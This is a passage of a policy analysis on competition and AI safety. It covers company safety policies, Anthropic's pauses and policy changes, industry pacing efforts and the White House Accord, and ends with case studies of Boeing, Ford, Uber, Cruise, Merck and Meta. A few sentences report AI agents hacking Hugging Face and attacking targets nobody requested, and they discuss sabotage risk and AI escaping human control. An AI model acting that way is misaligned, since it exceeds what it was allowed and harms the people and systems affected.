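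The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a document without changing how it builds a model. The leader has only a C+, so catching up with it is a modest achievement. In July 2025 no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI safe. Safeguards in that area are likely to cost companies the most, so the low marks fit the idea that competition on safety works mainly for inexpensive measures.

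METR's comparisons of safety policies list the elements that the policies have in common, such as danger thresholds and conditions for halting development, without ranking the companies. The lists help show how far an idea has spread, but a shared element can be demanding in one policy and vague in another.

### What companies did under their policies

Anthropic's record is the best one for comparing promises with conduct, because Anthropic has had a policy for longest and publishes a history of its changes. The policy led to some costly work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic says that the policy gave it the incentive to develop better filters and that the cost was reasonable. Some other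 companies have since introduced similar filters, as one would expect if competition spreads affordable safeguards.

In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on the few employees able to steal a model. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

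An earlier review by Anthropic (2026) found several small failures to follow the policy in its first year. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

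The highest-stakes change came in February 2026. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which an AI could do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic still did part of the work for such a case by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the policy did not require it.

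Anthropic has kept several of its newer and more modest promises. It published a long *Risk Report* (2026) in August, within six months of version 3.0. It had also promised to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of bypassing its own filters at least as effective as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October 2026. Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach, and it judges for itself whether it has reached them.

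The companies have also been more cautious at times than their written policies clearly required. After incidents in July 2026, Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and OpenAI paused some for two weeks, Nolan (2026) reported. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026). Nine months earlier, the company had given up its promise to pause, so the promise is a poor guide to what it would do.

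Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. The cost of the November pause is not yet clear. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that caution would help the company, or expected the delay to be too short for rivals to benefit.

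## Attempts by rival firms to slow down together

If AI companies race only because their rivals do, a credible offer to slow down together should change how they behave. Campaigners, employees and chief executives have called for a slowdown several times since 2023, but few of their calls included any commitments.

| Date | Attempt | What anyone promised | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | Nothing | Requested, but no leading company adopted it |
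| July 2026 | Statement by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Nothing | None |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's first essay on pacing, which three rivals endorsed | Anthropic will admit outside evaluators | None yet |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Six companies will set up internal controls and accept audits | None |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic delays a training run, pauses releases and waits 14 days before using new models to improve later ones | Yes, at Anthropic only |

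### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies in an open letter to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every major developer, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

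None of those three companies announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so OpenAI may not have planned to start that soon anyway. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and later reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 came out during the six months. None of them clearly surpassed GPT-4, so no one could tell from release dates alone whether a company had followed the letter.

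The letter was a weak test of whether rivals would slow down together, because no leading company offered to stop if the others did. Its threshold also favoured companies behind OpenAI, which could have caught up with GPT-4 while OpenAI paused. Some of the resistance had little to do with competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known how to use the time. The models of that year could not act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers.

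### Employees ask for the means to slow down

Anthropic raised the idea again in June 2026. According to Quartz, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier AI together. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that they based the proposal loosely on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

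In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to slow down later but did not want a pause.

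The statement is good evidence that senior people at rival companies shared a worry. It is weak evidence of what their employers would give up, since signing it required no concessions from the companies. It also followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an event that alarmed all the companies at once.

### Amodei's essay and its reception

On 12 September Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on risk can keep up. The essay gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of AI agents acting together against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. The essay proposes three steps:

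1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outsiders such as METR the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how each side would verify them.

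Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not cause one. Amodei left the limits on speed to an agreement that did not yet exist, and gave no figure for them.

The rivals answered within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In these replies, none of the three named a step that his own company would take. Altman had said in an interview the day before the essay came out that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, so the postponement was probably not a response to the essay.

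In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin writes that the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. That description fits an assurance game better, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would do better by racing even if it were sure the other would slow down.

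### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The promises are voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

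On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

None of these terms limits speed, so Gan's model predicts that the Accord will not slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also used the signing to back a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

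Nvidia's signature is another sign that the Accord does little to restrict development. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented from the call for pacing two weeks earlier (Parekh, 2026, in the industry newsletter *AI*). The company sells the chips used to train AI, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

### What the companies did next

The September statements did not stop releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by October, after its August delay, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 by 9 November. Anthropic's October filing included $800 billion in promised spending on computing power, some of which it may have promised before the essay. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November, while OpenAI kept its own on hold.

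The clearest change came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed some of its own work:

- It put off pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. The delay is at least six weeks and will be longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can still use it.
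- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and delayed the full use of one model inside the company.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

Amodei did not attribute any of this to a safety incident. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

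#### How much six weeks costs

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it if all its work stopped for six weeks while its rivals kept going. But Anthropic delayed only pretraining, and it can recover some of the time if it has more chips in January. For example, if a training run would have taken 100 days starting in November, 10% more computing power in January would shorten it to 91 days, recovering 9 of the 42 lost days.

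Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 early on the day of the announcement, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. Martin points out that AI shares had fallen after the September calls for a general slowdown. Investors may worry more about an industry-wide slowdown, which could reduce spending everywhere, than about a short delay at one company.

#### Fourteen days or ninety

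Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to improve the next one. If new frontier models finished training 70 to 111 days apart, like the releases of Opus 4 to 4.7, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for 13% to 20% of the time before its successor arrived. A 90-day wait could last until the successor was ready, so researchers would often have to work with the previous generation.

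Anthropic will do 14 days alone, while its chief executive would accept 60 to 90 if everyone had to. The gap indicates only roughly how much rivalry restrains the company, because supporting a law that may never pass requires no sacrifice, and because Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment that it may extend.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly small. If AI needed six more generations to escape human control, waiting 14 days per generation would delay the escape by only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei replies in the November essay that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first and careful developers can make it safe. Amodei adds that Anthropic would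 stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

#### What the test has shown so far

Anthropic's delay is evidence against the strongest claim about the race, that no leading company can slow down until its rivals do. But the delay was modest, which fits the weaker claim that rivals limit how much a company will slow down on its own.

Nobody has yet tested whether a joint offer would achieve more. In September the leaders agreed on a direction, but none of them made an offer that another could accept or refuse, such as a 60-day wait at Anthropic if OpenAI and Google did the same and let evaluators check. A refusal would be strong evidence that the companies have reasons to race besides fear of each other. As of early December, it is also too soon to know whether Anthropic will resume training in January, how much ground it will lose, or whether its rivals will delay training too. OpenAI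 echoed the call for guardrails on the day of the second essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but that endorsement does not commit it to a delay.

### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that applied to every company could preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that publicly choosing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most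 advanced AI illegal.

Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the winning company set the pace. In a newsletter about the article, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

Anthropic's best reply to Sacks is its conduct in November. A company that wanted only to keep its lead would support limits on everyone but would not hold back its own training while rivals continued. Anthropic has partly met his challenge, though investors did not seem to mind what it gave up. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small newcomers, but it could still slow one that was about to overtake the leaders.

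The proposal may be sound even if the motives behind it are mixed. Karpf and Amodei both want outside rules, but they differ mainly over how much to trust the industry until governments write them.

### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading firms to slow down gives those behind them time to catch up. Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the lead of American companies at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay by all of them would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, or almost half of the shorter lead that Raschka measured for public models.

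Supporters of pacing hope to lengthen the lead by limiting chip exports to China, while also talking to China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each side find out about accidents, but it would not commit either to slowing down.

American companies that are behind raise a similar problem. Musk gave up nothing by agreeing with Amodei, since SpaceX would gain if Anthropic slowed down and SpaceX did not. An agreement would have to bind these companies too, or let the leaders speed up again if a follower came close.

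### Agreeing on what to measure

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that no one knows what pacing means or how to enforce it, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want. The choice of what to limit matters because a company could comply with a limit while evading its purpose. For example, if an agreement delayed only the start of pretraining, a company could use the same chips to improve its existing models.

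Embedded evaluators could notice this, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Karpf objects that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is misleading, because supervisors influence banks only when a government can punish the banks. The November proposals partly answer this objection by letting government testers or licensed outsiders block both the release of a model and its training inside a company, but that would require legislation. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products may also violate competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support.

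### The position of the US government

The companies are asking for help from a government that wants American AI to stay ahead of China's. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the Accord's launch. According to Parekh, Washington had earlier dismissed the call for pacing as a hoax.

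Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that care and progress need not conflict, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The argument is most persuasive for short delays that prevent an accident, since a serious accident could lead to a much longer halt. It is less persuasive if China can use each delay to catch up.

Democrats were calling for new restrictions on AI in November, and Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas. Such a law would bind American companies that have made no promises, but not their competitors in China.

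## Safety failures under competition in aviation, cars, drugs and social media

Companies in older industries have also rushed products to market to keep up with rivals, and inquiries and lawsuits have made many of their internal documents public. Readers can sometimes use these documents to trace how a rival's move changed a company's decision, which safeguard failed as a result, and what harm followed. The documents also show other causes, which in several famous cases would probably have been enough to cause the failure without competition.

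### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing at first saw little threat. James Albaugh, head of its airliner division, told employees in January 2011 that Boeing would probably not put new engines on its own 737 and would instead build a new small plane by about the end of the decade. American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, but that spring, according to The New York Times, its chief executive phoned Boeing's and told him that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By the end of August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines, and had commitments for 496 of them.

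After an 18-month investigation, congressional staff reconstructed these events in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The events are strong evidence that competition from Airbus changed a major decision at Boeing. Boeing also had a financial reason to choose new engines, which one analyst estimated would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane. But the same saving had been available in January, when Albaugh argued against new engines.

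The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

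Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing about $390 million. In 2013 Boeing's managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have made simulator training necessary. Other decisions kept regulators and pilots from learning how much MCAS mattered:

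- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines or their pilots.
- In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes of their meeting warned that calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".
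- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later it obtained the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a very similar way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

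The committee blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. The FAA had delegated much of its approval work to Boeing employees, and 39% of those who answered a 2016 company survey felt "undue pressure". Mistakes at Lion Air also contributed to the crash. The day before, another crew had the same fault and stopped it by cutting power to the controls that MCAS was moving, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

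A completely new plane would not necessarily have been safer. Boeing's 787 was a new design, and regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Investigators found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight in that case too. Some current and former employees trace Boeing's problems to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they say, finances began to take priority over engineering.

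The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Any partisan bias would affect the overall verdict on Boeing more than the test result and the meeting minutes, which come from the company's own documents.

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing hurriedly updated an old design, and probably helps explain why it promised airlines cheap training. It doesn't explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor, which Boeing later changed to two, or why the company didn't disclose the simulator result. The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. On those two figures alone, simulator training would have been cheaper if it cut the chance of such a loss by more than about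 2 percentage points. Boeing's managers either thought the risk was lower than that, feared losing other customers too, or never made the comparison.

### The Ford Pinto

In the late 1960s, Volkswagen and Japanese companies were selling small cars that American manufacturers struggled to match. Ford responded with the Pinto, designed to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The California Court of Appeal, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), called it "a rush project" in which styling came before engineering to an unusual degree. The styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's own tests, rear impacts at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank.

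The case concerned a Pinto that stalled on a California freeway in 1972 and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. According to the appeal court, changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision like this one. But the appeal judges had to interpret the evidence in favour of the side that had won at trial, so their account is not neutral.

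Federal investigators counted 27 deaths, far fewer than the 500 to 900 burn deaths that Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) attributed to the car, which it called a "firetrap". Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected the popular account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). The article also showed that people had misunderstood a notorious memo in which Ford weighed the cost of a safety improvement ($137 million) against the value of the deaths and injuries it would prevent ($49.5 million). Ford wrote the memo for the federal regulator in 1973, when the Pinto was already on sale, and it concerned rollovers in all American cars and light trucks, not rear-end collisions in Pintos.

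Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reproduces figures from Schwartz that compare the Pinto with other small cars. The Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. It had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars a year, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. But its death rate in rear-end fires, the kind of accident that made it famous, was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. That comparison is uncertain because the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, lowered the average for the other cars, and repairs after 1977 lowered the Pinto's rate.

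Foreign competition helps explain the Pinto's limits on price and weight. The evidence that it also forced a dangerous schedule is weaker. According to popular accounts, Ford planned to develop the car in 25 months instead of the usual 43, but some histories date the start of development to mid-1967, about three years before production began. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testified that top managers knew the fuel tank was weak and left it alone to save money. A company without rivals could have made the same choice, because no federal standard for rear impacts was yet in force. Chevrolet's Vega, which competed for the same buyers, passed rear-impact tests that the Pinto failed, so competing in that market did not require the Pinto's design.

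### Driverless cars at Uber and Cruise

Late in 2017 Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, started running cars near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody at the wheel. Uber was testing in the same area with human operators who were supposed to take over in an emergency. Around this time Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never identified her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). It was then roughly 100 metres from her, travelling at about 40 miles per hour. The software recognised the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres away. Even then it could not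 brake hard, because Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving to avoid "erratic behavior", according to Fortune (2018). Uber relied on the operator to act but had not designed the system to alert her, and she was watching a video on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, focused on Uber's safety culture in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found that the immediate cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk.

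That list does not include rivalry. Waymo's progress may have encouraged Uber to cut corners, and the timing of the change from two operators to one fits this explanation. But using one operator also halves the cost of staffing a test car, and Uber wanted driverless cars partly so it could stop paying human drivers. Uber could have had both motives without a competitor. Whatever the reason for leaving out an alert for the operator, a rule could have required one, and the NTSB urged federal regulators to address the lack of safety requirements for tests on public roads.

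Five years later, Waymo was competing with Cruise, owned by General Motors, to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed both to charge for rides at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but struck her. The taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet and badly injuring her.

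Cruise's executives then did not make clear to regulators that the car had dragged her. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted filing a false accident report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

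Cruise had told investors to expect rapid growth, and falling behind Waymo may have made its executives more reluctant to discuss the worst part of the crash. The law firm's explanation does not depend on these pressures. Waymo faced the same competition in the same city and kept its permits, so competition cannot have been the only cause.

### Vioxx and Celebrex

Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. In the late 1990s, rival companies were developing painkillers meant to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. The FDA approved Celebrex, sold by Searle and Pfizer, on 31 December 1998 and Merck's Vioxx less than five months later. Merck had strong reasons to catch up, but it could not launch early by skipping trials. The competition therefore moved to the years after approval, when companies choose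 which further studies to run, how to interpret them and how hard to advertise.

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, which would also help it compete with Celebrex. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Serious stomach problems were about half as common with Vioxx, but the rate of heart attacks was 0.4% in the Vioxx group and 0.1% in the naproxen group.

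Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, the results could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, though it would require naproxen to protect the heart far better than aspirin does. The journal's editors wrote in 2005 that the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and that at least two of its authors had known about them months before publication. Merck replied that they had happened after the trial's planned cut-off date. With those three included, there were 20 heart attacks with Vioxx and 4 with naproxen.

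The FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label describing Vioxx's heart risk until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits.

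Rivalry with Celebrex gave Merck a reason to play down the warning, since doctors could easily switch patients to the other drug. But Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year, which Merck would have wanted to protect even without a competitor. Competition also did some good, because Merck might not have run such a large trial so soon if it had not needed to prove an advantage.

Drug companies must finish the trials a regulator demands before they can sell a drug, which limits how far competition can reduce testing. But these trials protect patients only from dangers they are large and long enough to detect, and the company still controls much of the evidence gathered after approval. Congress partly corrected this in 2007 by giving the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale.

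### Instagram and teenage users

Social media companies need no approval before they launch a feature. Meta, then called Facebook, added disappearing "stories" to Instagram in 2016 after Snapchat had made them popular, and short videos in 2020 to compete with TikTok. The New York Times reported in 2021 on an internal company memo warning that Instagram would lose its "pipeline" of future users if it lost its foothold among American teenagers.

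Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave thousands of internal documents to journalists and officials that year. According to one 2019 slide, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems, and that many teenagers had said Instagram helped them with other difficulties. The surveys asked teenagers how they thought Instagram affected them, so the results could not establish cause and effect.

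Lawsuits have provided more direct evidence about one safeguard, making teenagers' accounts private by default. According to a brief by lawyers suing Meta, made public in November 2025, the company's researchers recommended this in 2019, and its growth team then estimated that Instagram would lose about 1.5 million teenage users a year as a result. Meta made new accounts private for users under 16 in 2021, and extended the protection to all teenagers only in 2024. It says the lawyers chose misleading quotations.

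Courts have ruled separately on competition and on harm. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, found that Meta did not hold an illegal monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube competed strongly with it. In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The next day a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently and harmed a young woman who began using them as a child. Snapchat's owner and TikTok had settled before that trial.

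Neither jury had to decide why the companies designed their products as they did. Advertising pays for Instagram, so Meta earns more when people spend more time on it, whether or not they would otherwise have used TikTok. Competition probably made Meta less willing to lose teenagers, but the growth team's objection would make sense even if Meta had no rivals.

### Where competition was decisive

Competition was decisive if the company would probably have acted differently without its rival. The table separates decisions that rivalry may have changed from other causes of the harm.

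| Case | What rivalry changed | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The choice to update an old plane quickly, and probably the promise of cheap training | Concealment, delegated approval, reliance on one sensor |
| Pinto | Limits on price and weight, and perhaps the schedule | Cost savings, no rear-impact standard |
| Uber | Perhaps the pace of testing | Poor supervision, weak state oversight |
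| Cruise | Perhaps the pace of expansion | A software error, incomplete disclosure |
| Vioxx | Later trials and promotion | Large sales at risk, slow changes to the label |
| Instagram | New features, and more effort to keep teenagers | Income from advertising, no approval before launch |

Boeing is the only company here documented to have reversed course in direct response to a rival's move, and even so, competition did not require its worst decisions. In the other cases, a company that wanted to save money or protect a profitable product could have caused the same harm without a competitor. Concealment matters most in the Boeing, Cruise and Vioxx cases. Companies may hide problems because bad news sends customers to rivals, but they also do it to avoid lawsuits and regulation.

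Ford, Boeing, Uber, Cruise and Merck were all trying to catch up with a rival that had moved first or was ahead. This fits the idea that firms take more risks when they are behind, but the laboratory evidence for that idea is weak. These five cases cannot establish it either, because people remember them for what went wrong.

#### Why failures are a biased sample

Investigators study crashes and withdrawn drugs but rarely study launches that went well. Suppose companies develop 200 new products, 160 under strong competition and 40 under little, and 5% of each group cause a serious accident. That makes eight accidents in the first group and two in the second. Someone who reads all ten inquiries will find strong competition in 80% of them, even though it made no difference to the risk.

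Inquiries also make ordinary behaviour look sinister in hindsight. Managers of the 737 MAX kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the House committee treated as a sign of schedule pressure, but many successful projects have had such clocks too. The committee also had evidence that Boeing cut 2,000 hours from a set of electronics tests to save money. This evidence is more useful because it identifies a specific reduction in safety work, but it does not show that those tests would have found the flaw in MCAS.

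A better comparison includes rivals that faced similar pressure and avoided the same failure. Airbus also put new engines on an old design, but no crash has exposed a flaw in the A320neo like the one in MCAS. Celebrex stayed on the market, and a trial of about 24,000 patients published in 2016 found that moderate doses were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. These comparisons show that pressure alone did not make failure inevitable, but measuring how much it raised the risk requires data on many companies, including those where nothing went wrong.

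### Differences from AI

Licensing is probably the most important difference. Aircraft and drugs need approval before sale, while no American law requires a company to prove that a frontier AI model is safe before releasing it. Competition can therefore reduce testing more at an AI company than it could at Merck. But the 737 MAX was also licensed, and after its first crash a draft FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. A licence for AI would likewise be of little use if the examiners checked the wrong things or depended on the developer to disclose its worst test results.

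**Liability** has made companies in these industries pay for some of the harm they caused, though often years later. It works best when investigators can connect an injury to a product. They can examine the wreckage of a burned car or a crashed plane, but it may be very hard to prove that a criminal needed a particular AI model to carry out an attack. Vioxx is a closer comparison because nobody could tell which of its users would have had heart attacks anyway, so researchers had to compare large groups of patients.

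AI also lacks an established system for investigating accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the companies it investigates and publishes its findings, so companies can learn from each other's crashes. Outside evaluators of AI models often lack that independence, which makes it harder to learn whether shortened testing contributed to an accident.

Finally, in most of these failures, the company or a regulator could stop the product from doing more harm. Merck stopped selling Vioxx, Ford recalled the Pinto in 1978, and regulators grounded the MAX. An AI company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded or stolen. The power to stop a product helps only if someone uses it in time. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer as many as 15 fatal crashes over its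 lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

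## Statistical studies of competition and care in other fields

Researchers can avoid the bias of studying only famous failures by looking at a whole field and comparing firms that face strong competition with similar firms that face less. In studies of this kind, competition seems to have reduced care among scientists and vehicle-emissions testers, but not at nuclear plants or airlines.

### Scientists racing to publish protein structures

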